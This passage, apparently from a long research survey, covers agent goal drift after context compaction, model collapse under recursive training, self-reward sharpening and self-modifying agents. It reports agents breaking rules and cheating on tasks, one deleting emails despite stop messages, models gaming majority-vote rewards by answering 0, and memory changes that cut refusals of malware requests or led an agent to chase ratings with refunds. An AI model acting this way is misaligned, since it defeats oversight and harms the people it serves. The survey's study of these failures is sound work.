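Most of the compaction results fit the idea that agents forget the rule, since restoring it restored obedience fully in ConstraintRot and partly in the inbox test. The stock-trading results fit the idea that agents copy their earlier actions, since a longer profit phase no longer led to more drift when those actions were cleared from the context.

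The behavior of OpenAI's model is partly an example of persistence, since it got around restrictions that had made earlier models stop and return to the user. In another example, from Salle and colleagues, some agents cheated on the software task, but they started before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context. Those agents were willing to break the rules from the start, and a long run gives them more chances to do so.

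Agents can also drift from an instruction that conflicts with values they learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favored one value over another, while code comments contained arguments against the rule. When GPT-5 mini was told to put speed ahead of a repeated security check, it was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth task. When the rule favored security and the arguments were for speed, the agent hardly drifted. The researchers infer that it was returning to values it already held.

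Some of these violations may have a more innocent explanation. A few of the comments looked like notices from a security reviewer or the legal department, which an employee might reasonably treat as newer instructions from the same company. The drift didn't always favor caution. Under pressure from comments, Grok Code Fast 1 broke a rule that protected users' privacy and reported doing so.

None of these studies clearly shows a change of values during a run. The model's weights stay fixed, so anything new has to be in its context or stored memory. Clearing both would restore the original agent, but until then a change held in text could still guide it. The moral positions that models revised after long debates are a possible example. To tell such a change from copying, researchers would need to give the agent a new kind of decision, where it has no earlier action to repeat. If its priorities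 had changed, it would apply them there too.

Asking an agent about its goal gives weaker evidence. At the end of each run, Arike and colleagues asked the models which goal they were "generally following". The answers matched the drift scores well, and after longer phases GPT-4o mini usually named a different goal from its original one. But a model could answer accurately by describing its recent purchases, without endorsing them. An agent that changes its own weights or instructions could alter its values more permanently.

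### Whether a steadier agent is harder to correct

Menon and colleagues raise an objection to making agents resist drift. An agent that can't stick to a goal for long also can't carry out a long deception, so current agents may be safer partly because they drift. A steadier agent might lack *corrigibility*, which means accepting correction from the people responsible for it.

The goal-reversal test gives some support to this worry. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept their original goal and failed to accept a new one. But GPT-5.1 held its goal through 30 quarters of pressure and still switched goals as soon as its system prompt changed. An agent can be both steady and correctable if it distinguishes instructions with authority from other text that accumulates in its context.

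That only helps if the correction comes from a source the model obeys. GPT-5.1 ignored the user's contrary request in every run of the obedience test, so a user who noticed a mistake in the system prompt couldn't have corrected it. The reversal test also didn't require the model to give up anything it had learned to value in training. It is harder to predict how a steady agent would respond to a correction that conflicts with its trained values, but Saebo and colleagues' results suggest that it might not follow the correction for long.

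Unsteadiness is a poor safeguard in any case, because after compaction agents usually keep the task and lose the limits on it. An agent with a harmful goal would probably keep that goal too. Forgetting also doesn't make an agent easier to stop. Yue sent several messages telling the agent to stop, but it kept deleting emails until she ran to the computer and stopped it. It's unclear whether the messages reached the model in time.

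## What happens when models train on their own outputs

The agents in the last two sections had fixed weights. If a developer trains a new model on text that earlier models wrote, errors can also pass to the new model. When developers repeat this over successive generations, the models can lose accuracy and diversity, which is called *model collapse*.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose the heights of a city's ten-year-olds follow a bell curve. A statistician measures 100 children and fits a bell curve to their heights by estimating the mean and the variance, which measures how spread out they are. The statistician then discards the measurements, draws 100 imaginary heights from the fitted curve and fits a new curve to those. Each curve is a very simple generative model, and each one after the first is fitted only to the output of the one before.

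The usual *maximum-likelihood* estimate picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. Its variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. On average this is slightly too small, because a sample's own mean lies closer to its members than the true mean does. With n samples,

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100, the curve loses an average of 1 percent of its variance per generation. After 100 generations, an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, remains. A typical run ends with about 13 percent. The average is higher because the variance grew by chance in a few runs.

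Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays constant. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. This happens because random gains and losses multiply, so a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the original variance. With n = 100 samples per generation, a typical run would lose about 64 percent of its variance in 100 generations. The time this takes grows roughly in proportion to n, so a curve refitted to a million samples per generation would hardly change in 100 generations.

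### Why rare cases disappear first

Narrowing affects the extremes most. If the variance falls to 37 percent of its original value and the mean stays the same, heights more than one original standard deviation from the mean become about three times rarer, and heights more than two original standard deviations away become nearly 50 times rarer.

Rare words can disappear when models train on their own outputs. Suppose a model records only how often each word occurs in a text, then writes a new text of the same length by drawing words at random with those frequencies. A word that makes up one in a thousand words has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a new 1,000-word text. If it is absent, the next model, trained on that text, gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. A word that makes up a tenth of the text is practically certain to survive.

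According to Suresh and colleagues, a word that occurred c times in the original text survives k generations with probability at least 1 − e^(−c/k). The table shows this bound for words of different frequencies.

| Occurrences in the original text | Minimum chance of surviving 10 generations | Minimum chance of surviving 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 63% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% |
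| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

### Three sources of error

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) give the best-known account of the problem in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output hardly resembles the original data. They trace both to three kinds of error.

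*Sampling error* arises because a finite sample always misses something, so it would disappear with unlimited data. It is the only error in the word example, and Shumailov and colleagues consider it the main one.

The *limits of the model class* cause errors that more data can't fix. For example, the distribution of heights in a mixed group of toddlers and teenagers has two peaks, and a single bell curve can't fit both. Without the other kinds of error, only the first model introduces this error, because the second is fitting the output of a single bell curve and can match it exactly.

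*Training error* comes from the learning procedure, which may not find the best model in its class even with unlimited data.

Generating the output can add further errors. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, when developers mix fresh real data into every round of training. It finds that truncation, or stopping the generation process slightly early, is enough by itself to make the models drift further and further from the real data.

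### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles. They then gave it each 64-token passage from those articles and had it generate the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset, used that model to generate another, and so on.

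The researchers measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the original articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Models trained only on generated text did worse but still learned part of the task. When each generation's training data included a random 10 percent of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

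Later models wrote more of the text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also began to write some text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with Revival architecture, while a model nine generations later listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The researchers suspected that repetitive text was the cause, so they penalized repeated phrases, but this doubled the perplexity.

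The experiment doesn't isolate sampling error because the models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random. This favors common text from the start. The main objection was to the assumption that the real dataset disappears after one use, which would seldom happen.

### What changes if the old data stays

Human text stays online when models add to it, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old training data with model outputs and adding the outputs to the old data.

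They worked out the difference for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d inputs. Each generation has T training examples, whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². The first model learns from real labels. Each later model learns from labels that its predecessors produced, with new noise added. After g generations, the expected squared error is

replacing the data: σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × g

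keeping all the data: σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²)

In the first formula, which comes from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues, the error grows by the same amount every generation. The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error is never more than 64 percent above the first model's. The terms of the sum shrink because generation g contributes only 1/g of the pooled data, so its noise shifts the model by 1/g as much and adds 1/g² as much squared error.

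Keeping the earlier data also makes the dataset larger, which alone might explain the improvement. To test this, the researchers tried a third version that discards all earlier data but generates a larger synthetic dataset each time. The table compares all three versions, with the first model's error set to 1. Figures for the third version are approximate.

| Generations | Replace | Replace with ever more data | Keep everything |
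|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

More data slows the growth of the error, but in this setting, only keeping the old data stops it. Language models with 9 to 125 million parameters showed the same pattern when trained on simple children's stories. Their test error rose when new stories replaced the old ones, rose more slowly in the halfway version, and stayed level or fell when the old stories remained. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so this experiment shows whether a chain of models stays close to its starting data but provides no particular evidence about human text.

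The result was less clear-cut for a model that generated faces. Even with the old data kept, its error rose slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses. The average error can therefore stay small while a model loses rarer features.

Keeping the data helps even more in the bell curve example. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that if the statistician never discards any data, the expected variance stays within a fraction 2/n of its true value, where n is the number of real measurements at the start. With 100 children, at least 98 percent of the variance remains on average after any number of generations, even if the statistician never measures another child.

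These guarantees rely on errors being random, so that they tend to cancel, but a habit of misreading percentages isn't random. Suppose every model in the regression example also shifts its labels by the same small amount b in the same direction. If each generation's data replaces the last, the total shift after 100 generations is 99b. If all the data is kept, the shift is b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 4.2b. This sum grows without limit as generations are added, so keeping the data slows the growth of a shared bias but doesn't stop it.

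### When keeping the old data is not enough

Random errors can also cause trouble in a full archive. In *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), Barzilai and Shamir study maximum-likelihood models that add n synthetic samples to the pool in every generation. They prove that these models stay close to the truth under certain regularity conditions, even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. Roughly, small changes to a model's settings must change its probabilities smoothly, different settings must give different distributions, and an output possible under one setting must be possible under all. The number n also has to grow with the number of generations, but only very slowly.

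Without such conditions, collapse can be almost immediate. Barzilai and Shamir constructed families of models in which the first model is excellent and the second has a fixed chance of being badly wrong, even though its training set still contains all the original data. Keeping the original data therefore doesn't always prevent collapse. The examples are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet the conditions, at least approximately, so the result doesn't predict collapse in language models.

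*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a more practical example. Many statistical projects have far more variables than they can use, so a screening step first selects the ones most closely related to the outcome. One of the paper's datasets has 4,088 gene measurements for 71 observations. When model-generated labels replaced the real outcomes, the selection drifted away from the genes that real labels would have picked. A model can't use a gene that screening has removed, however well it is trained afterwards. Keeping the old data prevents this loss only if the relevant genes still rank high enough in the pooled data. If the ranking has reversed, a larger sample makes screening more likely to select the wrong genes.

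Developers usually collect new data as well as keeping the old, and they often can't tell which of it a model wrote. Turgeman and Tirer found the exact condition under which the bell curve survives this mixing. For each generation, take the real data just added as a share of everything collected so far. The fitted curve approaches the true one if and only if the sum of these shares grows without limit:

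sum over generations of (real share of the new batch) × (new batch ÷ all data so far) = ∞

With batches of equal size, the batch in generation t makes up about 1/t of the total. Any constant share of real data, even 1 percent, is enough to bring the error to zero, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The real share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly, as 1/ln(t) does. If it falls as fast as 1/√t, the sum of each generation's real share times 1/t is finite, and the error levels off above zero.

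The condition concerns the eventual result, which can take impractically long to reach. When 99 percent of each batch is synthetic, halving the squared error of the mean takes about 10¹⁵ times as much data. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator on mixtures of real and generated pictures. Every mixture that included new real pictures produced a better model than the first, as the theory predicts. But when the synthetic share was large, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) derives a minimum rate of human data for models that choose among a fixed set of outputs, as language models do.

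### One name for several problems

Some of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three define collapse by average error: it rises at all, rises disastrously or grows without limit. Four define it by the models' output: variance falls to zero, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases vanish, or the models produce things that never occur in real data. The eighth defines it as a change in how much a model gains from additional data.

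Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In one study, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who trained it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

A single paper can also mix definitions. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, if a statistician keeps refitting a bell curve with the corrected variance, its expected distance from the original grows without limit while its variance goes to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean takes a random step in each generation with nothing to pull it back, not because the variance shrinks.

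The average distance keeps growing, but hardly any individual run follows that pattern. Suresh and colleagues show that the mean settles down in each run because its steps get smaller as the variance shrinks. The average grows only because of rare runs in which the variance happened to become large first.

The Wikipedia experiment counts as collapse under some definitions but not others. In an early version of the paper, perplexity rose and then settled 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's, so the experiment doesn't fit definitions that require error to grow without limit. Later models did write strange text that the first would never have produced, which other definitions count as collapse.

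Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a disastrous or unlimited rise in average error is unlikely under realistic conditions. They calculate that, if real models behaved like the word-counting model, developers could train trillions of them before noticing that they were approaching total collapse, in which only one word is left. They still expect models to lose rare cases, though they don't know how many or how fast. Schaeffer also co-wrote the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so this isn't an independent assessment of that paper. But models have kept improving rapidly as AI-written text has spread across the web, which is hard to reconcile with the more disastrous predictions.

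Average improvement is weak evidence about rare cases, and even counting them can be misleading. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) trained small generators on pictures of clothing. After six rounds of recursive training, a classifier still labeled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. Noise deliberately added to some of the generated data caused other items to be labeled as bags and made the real bags less typical, so the drop to 57 percent isn't a natural rate of loss.

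### Code models and carried-over weights

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) put four code-writing models through five rounds of training on their own output. In each round, a model wrote programs and the researchers trained it on 5,000 of them. One condition had no filter. In another, the filter was a fixed outside check, either that the program compiled or that it was long enough and not too repetitive. In a third, the model scored its own programs and the filter kept the top quarter.

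The table shows the percentage of HumanEval+ programming problems each model solved with the better of the two outside checks and with the better of the two kinds of self-review.

| Model | At the start | After 5 rounds, no filter | After 5 rounds, outside check | After 5 rounds, self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
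| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama 7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got much worse in every condition. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training of this kind needs outside verification, but these scores don't show that outside checks worked better. Self-review came out ahead for three of the four models on this test, and on a second test, MBPP+, two models did best with no filter at all.

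The outside checks were weak. For Qwen2.5-Coder in the last round, 90 percent of selected programs ran when programs were required to compile, compared with 33 percent without that requirement, but none of the main conditions tested whether the programs gave correct answers.

None of them trained a model on human-written programs for comparison either, so part of the decline may come from repeated fine-tuning on a small dataset. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes collapse from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material overwrites what a model learned before. The decline in the code experiment could involve both.

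Whether each generation starts from the previous one's weights also seems to matter. In *SIGMA* (2026), Gu, Pang and colleagues trained a language model for 50 generations on a mixture of real technical passages and the previous model's continuations of them. Every generation started from the same original weights in one version of the experiment, and from the previous generation's weights in the other.

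They measured variety by converting each output into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and calculating how widely the outputs spread out. On a logarithmic scale, variety fell by 151 when each generation restarted and by 1,537 when the weights carried over. Averaged over the 384 dimensions, the first drop corresponds to losing about a third of the variance per dimension and the second to about 98 percent. The steepest fall began around generation 20.

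This difference depends on the measure. A second, more conservative measure fell by 142 with restarts and by only 2 with carried-over weights, which reverses the order. Gu and colleagues attribute the reversal to collapse concentrating the output in a few strong directions, which inflates the second measure. That is plausible, but this was one small experiment, and both measures track variety, not correctness. If the finding holds up, restarting from the original weights protects a model in much the same way as keeping the original data.

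### How far this applies to agents

Model collapse comes from retraining, so drift during a run of an agent with fixed weights is a different process. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction for a fixed model that repeatedly processes its own output. Only the text changes between steps, and the sentences can become more or less varied.

The comparison works best for summaries. Each compaction builds on the previous summary, as the statistician fitted each curve to the output of the last, and a rule that one summary omits is lost to the next, like a word whose count has reached zero. But summaries probably drop limits on the agent's behavior because the agent can continue without them, not because the limits are rare.

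Keeping the originals helps here too. Suppose the charity's agent rewrites its list of findings every day, and each rewrite drops 10 percent of the unusual results. After five rewrites, each based on the previous list, 59 percent of those results remain. If the agent works from its original notes each time, 90 percent remain.

But the notes are also the agent's own output, so saving all of them is like saving every imaginary height after throwing away the measurements of real children. A complete archive would still contain Monday's 5 on Friday. The published papers are the agent's equivalent of real data.

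The comparison doesn't hold for knowledge the model gained in training. The statistician's second curve contains only information from 100 samples, while an agent's model retains everything from its training at every step. An agent that hasn't mentioned randomized trials all week can still explain what one is. It can permanently lose only information that is specific to this run, such as the charity's rules.

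An agent can also test its work against the question and improve it, as models did on SAT problems, whereas nobody in the bell-curve example checks whether a height is plausible. But self-conditioning can make an agent's errors multiply in a way that independent random draws don't. The 1/n rate can't predict how fast an agent will drift, because nothing in an agent's run corresponds to n, the number of samples. The mathematics of collapse therefore adds little support for premise 3, that uncorrected errors make further errors more likely. That premise needs evidence from experiments with agents and their contexts.

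Collapse can literally happen when a developer trains a new model on transcripts of such runs. The transcripts contain web pages, test results and people's replies as well as the agent's own writing, so training on them is closer to mixing real and synthetic data than to replacing all the real data with synthetic data. The real data may protect the new model less than its share of the transcripts suggests, because this kind of training usually teaches a model to imitate what the agent wrote, not the pages it read. For example, a transcript from the charity's project might include both "from 80 to 84 percent" and the mistaken note, and the new model would be trained to write the note.

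Most of the theory also assumes that developers train on the previous model's unfiltered output. In practice, they tend to pick the runs that seem to have gone well. This could remove the mistaken note or reinforce it, depending on who or what judges the runs.

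## Learning from the model's own judgement and experience

Developers can continue training a model without an answer key or human ratings if the model judges which of its own runs went well. An agent can also learn from experience without training, by adding to its memory or rewriting its own tools and instructions. In both cases, the model's current judgements, right or wrong, help shape the agent that starts the next job.

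### How agreement becomes a reward

In *self-reward*, developers use the same kind of reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, but compute the reward from the model's own output. With majority vote, the model answers a question several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. With certainty rewards, a program scores each attempt by how confident the model was in the words it wrote. Both methods assume that a model is usually right when it is consistent or confident.

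He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what majority vote does to a model. Each update aims for a higher reward without moving too far from the current model, and a constant, β, sets how heavily that movement counts against the reward. The best trade-off multiplies the probability of every attempt that ends in the favoured answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the favoured answer has probability p, its odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and

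new odds = e^(1/β) × old odds

This formula applies whether or not the favoured answer is right. A real training step goes only part of the way to the best trade-off, so it multiplies the favoured answer's odds by less than e^(1/β), but the odds still rise. This shift of probability towards answers the model already favoured is called *sharpening*.

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in 40 percent of its attempts, the right answer in 35 percent, and various other answers in the remaining 25 percent. Each round of training doubles the weight of the most common answer relative to all the others.

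| Rounds | Favoured wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 15.9% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 9.2% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

The model becomes more confident as its chance of being right falls. The mistake also becomes harder to correct later, because reinforcement learning can reward the right answer only when the model produces it. A group of eight attempts would include the right answer 97 percent of the time at the start, but only 19 percent of the time after five rounds.

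The table assumes that the wrong answer wins every vote. With only eight attempts per vote, the right answer would win the first vote about 44 percent of the time, if ties are broken at random and the other answers are too scattered to win. That win would raise the right answer to 52 percent and make it the favourite. The proof by He and colleagues that the favoured answer approaches certainty assumes that the favourite never changes, which is reasonable when each vote includes many attempts.

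Sharpening can still raise a model's score on a whole set of problems. Suppose that on six of ten problems, the right answer is the model's most likely answer, with a probability of 50 percent, and the other four are like the one in the table. The model starts out right 44 percent of the time. After many rounds it is always right on the six and always wrong on the four, so it scores 60 percent. It has gained 16 points without learning any new answers, and it can no longer solve four problems that it sometimes got right before. It is also certain of all ten answers, which gives an expected calibration error of 0.40 and an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence no longer helps anyone decide which answers to recheck.

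### Gains followed by decline

He et al. trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems, using five different self-rewards. At first, majority vote matched or beat training with the true answers. Then the model's answers kept becoming more consistent with each other while its accuracy fell. All five rewards produced gains followed by a decline, though the declines looked different.

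| Reward | What earns a high score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Matching the most common answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of all the word probabilities | Answers became too short |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next word | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the words written | Repetitive text |

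Multiplying probabilities favours short answers. If every word has a probability of 90 percent, a ten-word answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-word answer scores 0.00003. Averaging removes that bias, but the model can then raise its average by repeating words that are easy to predict.

Better settings delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. He et al. varied four training settings for each reward, and nearly every combination eventually led to a decline. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

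They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using one of the entropy rewards. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial top answer, whether right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

He and colleagues conclude that the timing of the decline depends on how well the model's confidence matched correctness at the start. They base this on a comparison of seven models, which collapsed after 14 to 195 steps under deliberately harsh settings. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. The starting model clearly matters, but this is only indirect evidence about calibration, because a generally stronger model might both last longer and gain more from training. Batch size and the number of attempts per question also changed the timing a lot, although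 the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable.

### One answer to every question

Sharpening each problem separately explains the gains in accuracy better than the decline. In the ten-problem example, accuracy rises to 60 percent and stays there, but real models can do much worse because they can learn to give the same answer to different questions.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote among the model's own attempts. Its scores improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on answering 0 to every question. In one example from step 846, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In another from the same step, it derived the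 right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its attempts agreed, so they all earned the full reward.

In these two examples, the model could evidently still solve the problem. Anyone who read its reasoning would have noticed the failure, but the reward depended only on the final answer. More training of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward.

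The number of training problems affects whether the model collapses. He et al. trained a model for 600 steps on each of several random sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. It stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They suspect that a small set changes the model only locally. With 32 problems, its outputs moved about half as far from the original model's as with 512.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the threshold as a race. In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, and the preference for one of them is

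preference on a problem = that problem's own setting + λ × a setting shared by all problems

The shared setting stands for anything that moves all the answers the same way, such as a liking for short answers or for a particular number. The constant λ is its strength. With N problems, each problem's own setting receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared setting receives all of it. With more problems, the model therefore takes longer to settle on separate answers, which gives a small shared bias more time to grow.

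Whether the bias grows depends on how undecided the model is. With three attempts per vote, and a probability p of giving one of the two answers, training pushes the model towards that answer with an average strength of

push = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

While p is between 21 and 79 percent, a small nudge towards an answer also increases the push towards it, so a bias shared by many undecided problems reinforces itself. Outside that range, the bias shrinks. The bias grows by a factor of about e^(λ²NG) by the time the problems leave the range, where G is larger for less confident models. The table uses λ = 0.1 and a model that starts 62 percent confident, for which G is 0.51.

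| Problems | Growth of a small shared bias |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 times |
| 500 | 13 times |
| 1,000 | 170 times |
| 2,000 | 29,000 times |

In practice, the growth stops once all the answers agree. In Ding's simulations with these settings, collapse became more likely than not at about 536 problems. The race also fits He and colleagues' experiment, in which every set had the same number of steps, so the model practised each problem 600 times in the set of 32 but only about 38 times in the set of 512.

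Ding hasn't tested the theory on a language model. The closest test used a small neural network that compared the sums of two groups of digits. The network never collapsed when its design ruled out a shared bias, and it collapsed again when Ding put one back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory's predictions of which networks would collapse were right no more often than a forecast that all of them would.

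Rewarding Ding's network for varying its answers across problems stopped it from giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance. Its answers were balanced between the two options but followed another pattern unrelated to the task.

### Where self-reward works

Self-reward has been most successful on small sets of problems. In *test-time training*, the model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. He et al. used this method on 40 problems from a maths competition. The model improved on those problems and on a separate, harder competition, and it didn't collapse. An agent with a short list of hard questions could use the same method.

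Training on a small set prevents collapse but doesn't make the answers right. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was nearly always wrong. After training on them, the model was surer of its wrong answers but did better on other maths tests, so it can't have improved by learning correct answers to the 32 problems. He and colleagues cite other researchers' explanation that some of the early gain from self-reward may come from learning to present answers in the expected format. If the charity's agent trained itself on 40 confusing abstracts, it might get better at reading abstracts and also become certain that attendance rose by 5 percentage points.

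Rewards can also depend on the model's reasoning. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority-vote rewards by answering 0 to everything. Their method checks which of several candidate answers the model finds most likely at each step of its reasoning. It gives an attempt a higher reward if its final answer becomes the most likely early and stays that way. After this training, Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.2 percent on a maths test, up from 65.4 percent with worked examples in its prompt. It also scored higher than with two methods that used true answers. Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.2 percent, close to the 51.8 percent it reached with true answers. These results are strong for small models but don't rule out a later decline, since He and colleagues' model also did well at first.

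Earlier training affects how well self-reward works. In Rahman and colleagues' main comparison, only models specialized in maths improved with majority vote, and self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. But a Llama model that had failed with majority vote made substantial gains from self-reward after it was trained on 43,500 worked maths solutions, and larger gains when it had also been trained on a large amount of maths text beforehand. The researchers had kept only solutions with correct final answers, so self-reward's later success depended partly on external correction.

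The most promising exception to the pattern of decline is a model that checks its work against the question. He et al. trained models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and used each model's own verdict on whether its solution worked as the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checker, but they recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. One model, trained on 4,000 problems, improved from just over 60 percent correct to more than 80 percent. Majority vote had collapsed after far fewer problems.

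He et al. classify this as an external reward, but no information came from outside the model. It probably works because, as with the SAT problems where review helped, the question contains everything needed to check the answer. Even then, a model without instruction training succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. Checks by an outside program are more dependable because they don't change as the model does.

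### Agents that change themselves

Self-reward changes a model's weights. A *self-modifying agent* may also change its memory, its tools or its workflow, which is the order in which it calls models and combines their output. For example, the charity's agent might save its script for reading abstracts as a tool for future projects. If the script treats every percentage as percentage points, the agent can repeat Monday's mistake whenever it uses the tool.

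In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how making such changes by each of the four routes affects safety. They call self-improvement that leads to unintended harm *misevolution*.

Some of the models the researchers tested had updated their own weights by training on coding tasks they invented and solved, with a computer running the code to check the results. Every model became less safe on the tests, including tests of whether it would follow harmful instructions. Safety declined gradually in two models that the researchers followed for 200 training steps. The tasks contained no explicitly harmful material. Running the code gave the models external correction, but only on whether a program worked, so nothing in training rewarded a model for refusing to write a harmful one. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses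 from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, which was still below its level before the self-training.

**Memory and workflow.** For these two routes, the researchers asked agents to write malicious software before and after the agents had changed themselves to get better at ordinary coding. As a possible remedy, they reminded the agent with a memory to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, and told the agent with a new workflow to consider safety. The table gives percentages of requests.

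| Route | Result | Before | After | After, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory | Complied successfully | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Complied successfully | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The agent's memory contained strategies it had drawn from its own earlier coding work. These strategies cut its refusals almost in half without any change to its weights.

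The new workflow made three separate attempts at a task and then chose the best one. Although this looked harmless, Shao and colleagues found that the selection step favored more detailed solutions, which were sometimes more harmful. Making three attempts could by itself account for most of the drop in refusals. If the workflow refuses only when all three attempts refuse, and each does so independently 36.3 percent of the time, it will refuse 4.8 percent of requests, close to the 5.6 percent they observed. So the agent need not have become more willing to cause harm on any single attempt.

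An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue good ratings at the expense of the people it works for. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved consistently for 50 rounds, then gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. By round 60, it had learned to associate refunds with high ratings, and its safety had fallen sharply. Shao and colleagues saw similar behaviour in 40 short cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models often copied whatever had earned good feedback before, and they never acted unsafely in these cases without the memories. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the cases show that an agent can learn the wrong lesson from its history, but not how often an agent would build up such a history on its own.

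Eight models each made a tool for one task, then did a similar task with a hidden security risk, in which they could reuse the tool. On average, the agents handled 65.5 percent of the second tasks unsafely, either because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool carelessly. The 76 percent figure in the paper's introduction is for the worst model, GPT-4o. The researchers report no comparison with agents that wrote new code each time, so neither figure shows that reuse made the agents less safe.

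### Tracing a failure to a self-made change

An agent that fails after changing itself might have failed anyway, so *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared each self-modifying agent with a twin that couldn't change itself. The agents worked as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, and health and financial records. The self-modifying agent first did a series of ordinary tasks. It got feedback on whether it had completed them, and could revise its standing instructions, its handling of memory, or its tools. The researchers then froze it and gave both agents new tasks that tested safety, such as whether the agent would share private details with someone who didn't need them. Every test task could be completed safely.

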